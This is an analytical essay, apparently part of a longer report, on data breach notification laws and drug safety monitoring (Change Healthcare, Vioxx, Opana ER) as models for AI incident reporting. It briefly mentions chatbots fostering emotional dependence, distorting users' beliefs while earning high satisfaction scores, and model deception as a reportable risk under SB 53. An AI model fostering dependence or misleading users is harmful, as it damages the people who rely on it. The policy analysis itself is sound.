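Data breach laws mostly avoid arguments about how much harm a company caused, because a company that loses people's data usually has to report the loss before anyone knows whether a criminal will use the data. The oldest of these laws dates from 2003. Regulators have since written related rules that add small incidents together, but neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 does this.

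### What makes a breach reportable

California's breach notification law, the first of its kind in the United States, requires notice only for certain types of data. Originally, a business had to notify residents if an unauthorised person acquired their name together with an unencrypted Social Security number, driving licence number, or bank or card number with the code needed to use it. Legislators later added other data, including medical information. The law still doesn't require notice for a list of names and home addresses, although an address may be the most dangerous information to lose for someone hiding from a violent ex-partner.

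California has no "risk of harm" test, according to DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary. A business must therefore notify people even if it thinks nobody will misuse their data. Many other states don't require notice when harm is unlikely. Florida's test covers identity theft and other financial harm, but not embarrassment. A business there need not notify people if it investigates, consults the police and reasonably concludes that the breach will probably not cause financial harm of this kind.

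The number of people affected by a breach often determines who else must hear about it. In California, a business that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the letter to the state's Attorney General. The law firm Pillsbury notes that since 2012 this threshold has applied to "a single breach of the security system". A company that had five separate breaches of 400 residents each would notify 2,000 people without having to tell the Attorney General.

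The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bases the duty to report a breach on risk rather than on the number of people affected. *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* requires a company to report within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected as well, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. One leaked psychiatric record could trigger both duties. The company assesses the risk itself, but it must keep a record of the breaches it decides not to report so that a regulator can check those decisions.

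### Large and small health breaches

The American rule for health data combines these approaches. It presumes that any unauthorised use or disclosure of unsecured health data is a breach. To avoid reporting it, the organisation has to show a low probability that the data was compromised, considering what the data was, who received it, whether they viewed it, and what the organisation did to limit the risk. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer has to report deception by a model only if the deception demonstrates increased catastrophic risk.

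Organisations must tell affected patients about every breach, but they report large and small breaches to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on different schedules. The figures come from HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024.

| | 500 or more people | Fewer than 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for telling HHS | 60 days after discovery | 60 days after the end of the year |
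| Reports | 663 | 74,299 |
| People involved | About 242.9 million | About 340,600 |
| Average per report | About 366,000 | 4.6 |
| Investigations opened | 663 | 2 |

Small breaches made up 99% of the reports but only about 0.14% of the people affected, so they did not add up to a large total. Checking this is possible only because HHS collects reports of small breaches, even though it investigates almost none of them. No current AI reporting scheme could show whether small AI harms add up to a large total.

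The number of people affected is still a poor measure of harm. Many of the small breaches involved employees who looked up the medical records of colleagues, relatives or friends. A woman whose brother-in-law has read about her abortion may suffer more than most people whose details were stolen along with those of millions of others.

### Records and disruption at Change Healthcare

One attack, on Change Healthcare, accounts for most of the people affected by the large breaches. The company is a clearinghouse that passes claims and payments between American medical providers and insurers. On 21 February 2024, it discovered that criminals had broken in with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. It took its systems offline to limit the damage.

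Change Healthcare's first breach report to HHS, filed on 19 July 2024, estimated that 500 people were affected. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this is the minimum that leads to a public listing, and that the company was still counting. The final number was about 192.7 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*. A researcher who sorted that year's breaches by size in August 2024 would have found the breach that turned out to be the largest at the bottom of the list. HHS's form allowed the company to correct the number later, whereas the OECD's monitor grades an AI incident after a few days of news.

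The count of stolen records leaves out the interrupted payments. *The Cyberattack on Change Healthcare* (US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, 2024) describes how providers could neither submit claims nor receive money. Hospitals' first-quarter revenue fell 16.5% to 17.9% short of projections. At the end of June, the smallest providers were still missing about 7% of the revenue they had expected for that quarter from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A few providers closed or had to sell their businesses.

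*New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) summarises a Health Affairs study of the federal emergency payments, in which Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota examined nearly 4,400 hospitals. Hospitals that received help had, on average, 66% less Medicare revenue over the first six weeks than a year earlier. More than 300 hospitals with similar or worse losses received nothing, and these were more likely to be rural and independent. Most hospitals that got help received more than they had lost. An official list of disrupted hospitals might have helped the government direct the money better, but the breach reports contained only the number of patients whose data had been exposed.

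Much of the missing money arrived later. *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Medicare revenue at 476 hospitals that received help rose above its 2023 level in April and May as delayed claims came through. Year-end losses would therefore understate the harm. Large hospitals typically hold enough cash for four to ten months, but a small practice has to pay its staff every month. In an American Medical Association survey cited by the Office of Financial Research, 55% of doctors had used personal funds to cover their practice's expenses.

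Evidence about the effects on patients is weaker. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*, 74% of nearly 1,000 hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, but the association represents hospitals that were seeking relief, and the worst-hit hospitals may have been the most likely to respond. *Third-Party Access Cybersecurity Threats and Precautions*, a scholarly survey of healthcare organisations, also describes delayed care and medicines, and patients having to pay out of pocket. In December 2025, almost two years after the attack, Neprash's team still listed disruption to care as a subject for future research.

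Damage can also reach organisations that have no breach to report. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found disruptions at the emergency departments of hospitals near one that had been attacked. Those hospitals' own computers were working, so a breach database would have no entry for them.

### Is a risk of harm already harm?

Breach laws require notice of a risk, but American courts often refuse to compensate people for bearing it. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), the law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue that judges dismiss too many breach lawsuits because the victims have not yet lost money. A thief may wait years to use stolen data, while the victims have to watch their accounts and worry. Solove and Citron point out that courts already compensate for risk in other kinds of cases. Some let patients claim for a reduced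 chance of recovery after a late diagnosis, for example, and some let people exposed to toxic chemicals claim the cost of medical checks.

Citron and Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that a privacy violation often causes each person only some annoyance or inconvenience, which courts consider too slight to count, but that the aggregate harm across a large population is significant.

The US Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a service that compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of a false match. TransUnion had put misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people in the lawsuit, but it had sent only 1,853 of their reports to other businesses during the period at issue.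 The Court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 people could not claim damages over the alerts because nobody outside the company had seen them. The majority compared such an alert to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

After the ruling, people can still seek a court order to prevent an imminent harm, and the Court left open whether emotional distress about a risk could be enough to sue. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court allowed a former employee to sue after hackers published her data on the dark web, taking into account her distress and what she had spent on protecting herself.

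*TransUnion* limits who may sue in federal court, but it need not limit what a company reports. A regulator could require a record of all 8,185 false alerts and how many reached another business. Both numbers together would be more useful than either alone, because the 6,332 unsent alerts also help show how often the name-matching failed.

### Harm from several breaches combined

Criminals can combine data from different breaches. Suppose a fraudster takes out a loan in Maria's name using a Social Security number stolen from a hospital, a date of birth from a shop and a mother's maiden name from a family history site. If the lender required all three, each breach passes the "but for" test, because the fraud would have failed if any one of them hadn't happened. But Maria is unlikely to discover where the fraudster got each detail, and each organization can argue that the data it lost was useless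 by itself.

Proof is even harder when several companies lose the same information. If three companies had each lost Maria's Social Security number, and the thief was equally likely to have used any of the copies, each company would have a one in three chance of being the source. A civil court normally requires a probability of more than one in two, so Maria could lose against all three even though one of them was the source.

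A regulator could still estimate each company's share of a large number of such frauds, but only if it had lists of everyone exposed in the three breaches and everyone who later suffered fraud. Separate breach reports that give only the number of people affected would not be enough.

### The American rule on related incidents

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) originally proposed requiring public companies to disclose when a series of cyber incidents that were individually immaterial (not important to investors) became material in total. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* shows that the SEC removed this requirement from the final rules, adopted in 2023. A legal commentary on JD Supra calls the abandoned standard "vague and difficult-to-apply".

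The SEC defined a cybersecurity incident as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences". A company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that related intrusions can require disclosure even if each would be immaterial alone. The SEC's examples were repeated small attacks by the same intruder and attacks by several intruders who exploit the same weakness.

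The definition sets no minimum number of occurrences and no period within which they must happen. It also leaves out unrelated incidents, so a company would not add together forty minor breaches with forty different causes, even if the number suggests that its security is generally poor.

Materiality is also the wrong test for harm to outsiders. The Office of Financial Research notes that the Change Healthcare attack may have cost other businesses more than it cost Change Healthcare, and that the rating agency S&P expected no material effect on the parent company's credit rating. The attack could reasonably matter less to an investor in the parent company than to a doctor who could not pay her receptionist.

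### The European rule on recurring incidents

European financial companies have a much more exact rule. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), incidents that are not major individually count together as one major incident if:

1. they have occurred at least twice within six months;
2. they have the same apparent root cause;
3. together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

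Companies must check for recurring incidents every month. Very small companies and some others with simplified duties are exempt.

An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a sufficiently serious malicious break-in or passes at least two other thresholds, such as those for customers, transactions, reputation and duration. Suppose a bank with one million customers has three outages of its payment service in four months. The same software fault causes all three, but each outage affects different customers.

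| | Each outage | All three | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 40,000 (4%) | 120,000 (12%) | Over 100,000, or over 10% |
| Service downtime | 50 minutes | 150 minutes | Over 2 hours |

None of the outages passes either threshold alone, but together they pass both if the bank adds up the downtime as well as the customers. The bank would then have to send its supervisor one report with the combined figures, because a rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) requires companies to present recurring incidents "in an aggregated form". If the same 40,000 customers had suffered all three outages, the result would be less clear, because the regulation sets a threshold for the number of customers but doesn't specify how to count a customer affected more than once.

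The European rule would probably also cover the invented payment company that overcharged 400,000 customers by $50 each. The number of customers would pass the first threshold, and a fault lasting more than 24 hours would pass a second. But the $20 million in overcharges might not count, because the regulation measures economic impact by the financial company's own costs and losses, including any compensation it pays. A company that kept the money would therefore record a smaller loss than one that gave refunds.

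This is because the Commission did not design the rule mainly to measure harm to the public. Its stated reason is that recurring incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a company manages risk. The rule also applies to each company separately. If one supplier's fault caused a single short outage at each of ten banks, none of the banks would have a recurring incident, however many customers they had between them.

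The EU has adopted a nearly identical rule for digital businesses outside finance, such as cloud providers. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) gives the same six-month period and root-cause condition. But the combined incidents must meet a test of direct financial loss to the company, so even a large number of small harms to its users would not qualify by themselves.

There is little evidence yet of how financial companies have coped. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) reports 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per company. That rate is low, but the total combines single and recurring incidents, so it doesn't show how often the monthly checks found anything. Pillsbury (2026) describes reporting practices as inconsistent across the EU. Some companies may therefore be missing patterns that others would report.

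### Does disclosure reduce harm?

The best-known test of breach laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. American states adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with and without one. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

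The design is sound, but the complaints are an imperfect measure. Many victims never complain to the Commission, and a breach letter might prompt some to do so, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. The study also measured only one consequence of a breach and could not show whether disclosure reduced anxiety or service interruptions.

Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020) covered a longer period, 2005 to 2017, and also found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. Together, the two studies suggest that notification helps a little, probably both because victims take precautions and because companies want to avoid embarrassment.

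Many people do little in response to the breach notices they receive. In a 2016 survey by Lillian Ablon and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 26% of American adults recalled receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Of the people who had received notices, 62% had accepted free credit monitoring, but only 11% had stopped dealing with the company. Peter Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people which known breaches had exposed their email addresses, and found that the participants had been unaware of 74% of those breaches.

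These results are weak evidence of notice fatigue, the idea that people ignore warnings because they get too many, though they are often cited as support for it. People in Mayer and colleagues' study may have forgotten a notice, ignored it or never received one. A better test would compare people who receive many notices with similar people who receive few.

Regulators have clearer evidence of over-reporting. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, the UK's data protection authority said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third concerned incidents below the reporting threshold. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies should report a breach to the authorities only when the risk is high, and should have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. This would save work, but the authorities would no longer hear about many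 lesser breaches. The American health rule offers a less burdensome compromise by letting organisations report small breaches to HHS once a year.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Breach rules transfer best to AI systems that make recorded decisions about identifiable people. A company whose credit-scoring system has confused applicants with strangers can search its records for the wrong scores, just as a hospital can list the patients in a stolen file. The company can then report how many people were exposed to the error without first proving that any of them lost a home or a job, and others could investigate the harm later.

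AI incident reporting could also include notifying the victims. Under Article 73 of the AI Act and California's SB 53, incident reports go to authorities, whereas breach laws usually require a letter to the people affected. If the scoring company had written to Ana, she could have shown the letter to the letting agent and would have had a reason to trace later losses back to the error. Such letters could help reveal secondary harm that neither the company nor a regulator would otherwise connect to the system.

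The European rule on recurring incidents suits AI faults with a common cause, and a few proposals would copy it. Its six-month period is twice the longest period in Gomez and colleagues' procedure for grouping AI incidents, so slow patterns have more time to emerge.

The comparison with data breaches works less well for a companion chatbot that leaves its users isolated. A company can count the people whose records were in a stolen file, but dependence on a chatbot comes in degrees, so the company would have to set a threshold before it could count the people affected. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident also requires an "unauthorized occurrence", so it would not cover a product that works as its owner intended.

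The monthly check would also fail when harm is ongoing. If a chatbot harms some of its users every week, at least two cases will always fall within the previous six months. Once the total had passed the threshold, each check would produce the same result whether the harm was growing or shrinking. A bank can end a series of outages by repairing the software, but a chatbot company may not agree that there is a single root cause, since it can attribute each case to the user's circumstances.

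Harm that an AI system enables is different, because the AI company may have no list of victims. A company that sells voice-cloning software could find the account used to copy a young man's voice, but its records would not contain the name of the grandmother who was tricked into sending money.

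## What does drug safety monitoring teach?

A drug company usually cannot list the people its drug has harmed, whereas a hospital that loses a file of records can list the people in it. The company depends on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and most of these reports prove little individually. Drug regulators have therefore developed methods for finding harm in large numbers of weak reports, and rules that require companies to study totals as well as single cases.

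### One patient, one report

The basic record is the individual case safety report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the international standard for it in *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026). Each report describes one patient at one point in time and needs four elements:

1. a suspected reaction, or another observation such as an overdose or misuse;
2. a suspect drug;
3. an identifiable patient;
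4. an identifiable reporter.

People can report a suspected drug reaction without showing that the drug caused it. If a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the company must treat it as a suspected reaction even if the reporter has no opinion about the cause. Georgetown's annotators, by contrast, need a clear chain of events from an AI system's behaviour to the harm.

The fixed counting unit avoids the question editors faced with the Dutch benefits scandal, where one record could have stood for one family or thousands. But it also excludes victims who didn't take the drug. If a sedative makes a driver drowsy and the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's injury doesn't fit the definition of an adverse event.

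### Serious and severe

Drug regulators separate two ideas that AI severity scales tend to merge. A reaction is serious if it results in death, immediate danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. Doctors can also class another important medical event as serious if it might endanger the patient or require treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

"Severe" describes only an event's intensity. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) gives the example of a severe headache, which may have little medical importance. Even a mild heart attack is serious because it usually puts the patient in hospital.

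Companies must report a drug reaction within 15 days if it is serious and unexpected. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's official information does not describe it. For other reactions, whether and when companies must report varies by country.

An outcome test is easier to apply consistently than a five-point scale, because two people can agree on whether a patient went into hospital even if they disagree about how bad the reaction was. The FDA's examples of important medical events include the "development of dependency or substance use disorder". One patient's new dependence on a painkiller can therefore count as serious, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves it unclear whether emotional dependence on a chatbot could qualify. But the test is no better than an AI threshold at catching slight harm. If a drug made a million people a little tired, each report would count as non-serious.

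### From weak reports to a signal

A signal is a pattern in the data that suggests a possible new risk and justifies a closer look. The number of reports alone is a poor guide because a widely used drug gets more reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) used the UK's database of reported reactions to develop a simple alternative.

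The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. In this invented example, drug A may cause liver injury:

| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 (*a*) | 480 (*b*) | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 (*c*) | 99,000 (*d*) | 100,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

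For drug A, that gives (20 ÷ 500) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4. Liver injury is four times as common among reports about drug A as among reports about other drugs.

A small number of reports can produce a high ratio by chance. Under one rule, from a study in the catalogue of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a ratio is a signal only if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. For drug A the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so the ratio passes. EMA regularly screens its own database with the same ratio, according to a draft guideline from the agency.

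The combined pattern of the 20 reports is enough to make a regulator investigate, even if no single report proves anything. No AI reporting law leads to an investigation based on cases that are individually too weak to report.

### What the ratio cannot show

The ratio does not measure risk, because it does not account for how many people took the drug. If 10,000 people took drug A, the 20 reports would amount to one per 500 users. If 10 million people took it, they would amount to one per 500,000, but the ratio would still be 4.

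The ratio also depends on what else people report. Suppose a news story about drug A and nausea prompts 1,500 extra reports of nausea. The drug would then have 2,000 reports, of which 20, or 1%, involve liver injury. The ratio, which was 4, would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, although just as many people had damaged livers. A drug that doubled the risk of every reaction could have a ratio of 1 for all of them.

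Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) compare the ratio to the proportional mortality ratio, an older measure based on the share of deaths due to one cause. Cancer's share of deaths can rise simply because fewer people die of heart disease. The OECD's figures on themes in AI incident coverage have the same weakness.

### Why single reports missed the heart attacks

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. Merck developed it to cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. The company began selling it in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

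Heart attacks are common among older people, which makes extra ones hard to notice. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year and it gives five of them a disease that normally affects one person in a million. Doctors would expect almost no cases in a group that size, so five would stand out. Now suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 would have had a heart attack anyway and the drug causes another 200. The extra heart attacks harm 40 times as many people as the rare disease, but each doctor sees only an older patient with a common illness.

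David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, told the Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that three conditions would together guarantee a national disaster: millions of patients, a fairly common event, and even a relatively small increase in risk. He knew that Vioxx met the first two and spent nearly three years investigating the third.

In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined when case reports could have revealed the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. They found that the first report linking the drug to an acute heart attack entered the World Health Organization's international database in the last quarter of 2003. The statistical signal appeared a year later, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

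Those dates may make the reports look slower than they were. Patadia and colleagues list "acute myocardial infarction" as a search term but not the broader "myocardial infarction", so earlier reports under the second name could be missing. The choice of harm category can therefore affect when a signal appears, even for an event as clearly defined as a heart attack.

### What trials and health records found

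Clinical trials showed the problem more clearly because they compared groups. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* gives the numbers for two of Merck's trials:

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Rofecoxib 50 mg or naproxen, another painkiller | Rofecoxib 25 mg or a placebo |
| Average length | About 7 months | About 2.5 years |
| Non-fatal heart attacks on rofecoxib | 18 of 4,047 patients | 19 of 1,287 patients |
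| Non-fatal heart attacks in the other group | 4 of 4,029 patients | 6 of 1,299 patients |

The VIGOR trial, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000, compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group. The higher rate of heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck argued for the second explanation. The APPROVe trial resolved the ambiguity in 2004 by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo, which could not have prevented heart attacks.

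VIGOR also excluded many of the people most at risk. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that it left out patients with recently diagnosed heart disease, while 42% of Vioxx users in one later study had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Developers' tests of AI models could underestimate harm in the same way if they left out the most vulnerable users.

Studies of medical records supported the trials' findings. Graham's team used the records of 1.39 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation, including 26,748 people who had taken Vioxx. Compared with users of Celebrex, a rival drug, Vioxx users had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death at high doses and 1.5 times the risk at lower doses. In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) later used surveillance of a whole population and found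 that both drugs were associated with heart attacks.

Health records might have revealed the danger years earlier. Patadia and colleagues analysed European databases covering 30 million people and found that the data showed a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, about four years before case reports did. Their estimate that rofecoxib users had 4.5 times the risk of non-users is probably too high, because the method did not adjust for other differences between the groups. People who need arthritis drugs may already be more likely to have heart attacks.

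Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, reduced this problem by studying only people in the UK who had taken rofecoxib. They identified 3,218 who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure and analysed them in two ways:

- They compared these patients with similar rofecoxib users who had stayed well. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the difference became statistically clear three years after the drug's launch.
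- They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months. This suggested an 83% higher risk, and the signal appeared after two years.

The second method rules out fixed differences between people, such as family history. But more people were taking rofecoxib each year, so patients were more likely to be on it in the later period regardless of its effects. That may have inflated the 83%.

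All these reconstructions benefit from hindsight. The researchers knew which drug and which illness to look for, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to check thousands of combinations and would have found many false alarms.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

To estimate the total, analysts calculate how many more heart attacks happened than would have happened without the drug:

excess cases = years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

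Suppose people take a drug for a combined one million years. If eight in every 1,000 similar people have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug doubles that risk, the estimate would be 1,000,000 × 0.008 × (2 − 1) = 8,000 extra heart attacks.

Estimates for Vioxx differ widely:

| Extra cases | Where and what | Source of the risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| 27,785 | US, heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, 1999 to 2003 | Graham's Kaiser study, compared with Celebrex |
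| 88,000 to 139,000 | US, heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | VIGOR and APPROVe |
| 1.3 million | Worldwide, major cardiovascular events | APPROVe |

Graham produced both American estimates and called the lower one extremely conservative. The range in the second row comes mainly from different assumptions about how often such patients have heart attacks anyway, from 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 people a year.

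The worldwide figure, from Moslemzadeh and colleagues, is probably much too high. They applied APPROVe's rate of 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to 80 million users, but APPROVe's patients were in the trial for about two and a half years, and most people took Vioxx for much less time. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) reports about 20 million American users and 92.8 million prescriptions up to 2003, or roughly five per person.

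Merck disputed any estimate. A spokesperson said there was no reliable way to measure how much Vioxx people had used and that, since heart attacks also happen without the drug, nobody could say Vioxx had caused a particular one. Merck's chief executive told the Senate hearing that the available data did not allow an estimate, according to the Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, said of Graham's numbers, "These are not real deaths", because they came from a statistical calculation (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

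Merck was right that nobody could tell which patients would have had a heart attack without rofecoxib, but it was wrong about the total. The APPROVe trial assigned patients to rofecoxib or a placebo at random, so the drug was the most likely reason for the extra heart attacks. Prescription counts are also a usable but imprecise measure of exposure.

Kweder's objection is stronger for deaths than for heart attacks. Graham said that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died. But in VIGOR and APPROVe combined, seven patients on rofecoxib and seven in the comparison groups died of coronary heart disease. These numbers are too small to rule out deaths caused by the drug or to support a precise death toll.

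Even by the lowest estimate, the harm was a large public health problem. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol pointed out that with tens of millions of users, an excess risk of a fraction of a percent meant harm to thousands of people. An AI regulator could likewise act despite a wide range of estimates if even the lowest was unacceptable.

### Missing reports and late reports

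Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. A newer estimate by Moslemzadeh and colleagues also puts under-reporting above 90% for serious reactions, which doesn't suggest much improvement.

The numbers for Vioxx (rofecoxib) fit this pattern. By 2010 the World Health Organization's database, which collects reports from more than 100 countries, held 2,422 reports of acute heart attacks in people taking the drug. That is less than 9% of the lowest estimate of excess cases in the United States alone, and some of the reported patients would have had a heart attack anyway. Multiplying every drug's reports by the same number would not correct for this, because reporting rates vary with the drug, the reaction and the publicity.

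Publicity can also produce a surge of reports about old cases, which specialists call stimulated reporting. Patadia and colleagues found that 93% of the reported heart attacks happened before Merck withdrew Vioxx, although people reported them only after the warnings. The largest increases in reports came in 2006 and 2008, when nobody was taking the drug. Patadia and colleagues suggest that publicity, official confirmation of the risk and lawsuits may all have encouraged people to report.

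These late reports may well describe real heart attacks, and they are misleading only if an analyst counts them by the date they arrived. AI incident records should therefore include both the date of the harm and the date of the report. For example, publicity about lawsuits could account for part of the steep rise in the OECD monitor's matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2025.

### A regulator that counted misuse

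In 2017 the FDA acted against Opana ER, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Endo, because of what happened when people misused it. In 2012 Endo had replaced the original tablets with a version meant to be harder to snort or inject. According to the FDA (2017), people who abused the new version shifted significantly from snorting it to injecting it.

The FDA linked the injections to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a dangerous blood disorder. Its outside experts voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new version no longer outweighed its risks. In June 2017 the agency asked Endo to stop selling the drug, the first time it had sought to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed the following month, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*.

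These infections were downstream harm, because a person first had to obtain the drug, prepare it for injection and inject it in a way that could pass on a virus. A direct-link test would have excluded every case. The "but for" test would also have been hard to apply to individuals, since someone without Opana ER might have injected another opioid.

The FDA could compare how people abused the drug before and after the change, so it did not need to resolve each case. It then weighed the consequences against the drug's benefits, and its commissioner said the agency would consider risks from misuse as well as risks to the drug's "intended patient population". A regulator could do the same for voice-cloning software by checking whether a new version changed how criminals used it and how many people they defrauded.

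The case is less encouraging about speed and diffuse harm. The FDA made its request five years after the new tablets were introduced, and an outbreak of infection is much easier to notice than a slow rise in addiction. The FDA also had a power that California lacks under SB 53. It planned to withdraw its approval of the drug if Endo refused, whereas California does not approve AI models.

### Rules that make companies look at totals

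Drug companies must submit periodic benefit-risk reports as well as case reports. In these periodic reports, they combine evidence from case reports, trials and other studies, estimate how many patients have used the drug, and weigh its risks against its benefits. In the EU, companies normally submit one every six months for the first two years of sales, then yearly for two years, and every three years after that.

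Periodic reports can include events that do not qualify as individual cases. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, companies should record misuse, overdoses and unapproved uses even when no reaction followed, and discuss them in the periodic report where applicable. A change in how people misuse a drug could show up in these reports before it injures anyone.

Drug companies should also tell regulators as soon as possible about important findings that are not individual cases, such as a study suggesting higher mortality among users. An AI developer with a similar finding in its usage data would have no equivalent duty under SB 53 unless the harm amounted to a critical safety incident.

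A separate American rule covers trials of drugs that companies are still investigating. Since 2011, it has required sponsors to report three kinds of evidence that a drug may have caused a serious and unexpected reaction:

- a single case of an event that is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain liver injuries;
- one or more cases of an event that drugs do not usually cause but that is otherwise rare among the patients in the trial, such as a torn tendon;
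- an analysis showing that a common event happens more often in the group taking the drug than in a comparison group.

The third category was written for harms like heart attacks, where a single case wouldn't show whether the drug was the cause. The sponsor must compare the treatment and control groups and report a difference within 15 days of deciding that it qualifies. SB 53 has no such category, and Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't explicitly include one.

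Such a rule gets the evidence to a regulator but can't make the regulator act on it. The FDA received VIGOR's results in June 2000, but the drug's label didn't include the heart risk until April 2002. Graham blamed the delay partly on the FDA's structure, because the office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about later safety problems. He also objected that the agency wanted 95% certainty of harm before acting. That standard protects patients when a company has to prove that its drug works, but it can leave them exposed when someone else has to prove that the drug is dangerous.

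### Where the comparison with AI holds

A drug company has to produce periodic reports even if nothing dramatic has happened. Such reports would also suit widely used AI systems. The developer could state how many people had used the system, how many complaints of each kind the company had received, and what its own studies had found. Signatories to the EU's code of practice already promise some aggregate data, but they send it only with a report of a serious incident.

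Developers also have an advantage over drug companies in detecting small effects. They can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and compare the results within weeks, whereas APPROVe took years. A large company could include millions of people in the test, enough to detect a difference that would be invisible in any single conversation. The test would still need a good measure of harm, since satisfaction scores can be higher in conversations that distort users' beliefs.

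### Where the comparison fails

A 25 mg tablet of rofecoxib was the same drug in 2000 as in 2004, so researchers could combine several years of records. AI models can change within months. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of risky conversations that chatbots handled badly fell from 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October. If an analyst needed two years of data to find a signal, the data would mix several versions of a model, and the average would not describe any of them.

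A dose is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug. Researchers could separate patients who took more than 25 mg of rofecoxib a day from those who took less. A chatbot's dose might be the number of messages, the hours of use or the subjects people discuss. An hour discussing recipes is unlikely to affect someone in the same way as an hour discussing a delusion.

The greatest practical obstacle is access to records. Kaiser Permanente had prescriptions and heart attacks in the same system, so Graham's team could study Vioxx without relying on Merck for data. AI developers have records of who used a chatbot and what it told them, but the records of who became ill are in hospitals. Linking the two would mean matching private conversations to medical files, which many people would reasonably resist.

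In its guidance, the FDA asks drug companies to screen the websites and apps they control for possible drug reactions, but not those run by others. Those sites are a small part of a drug company's business, but a chatbot is itself a platform under its developer's control, so the same rule would require the developer to screen every conversation for signs of harm.

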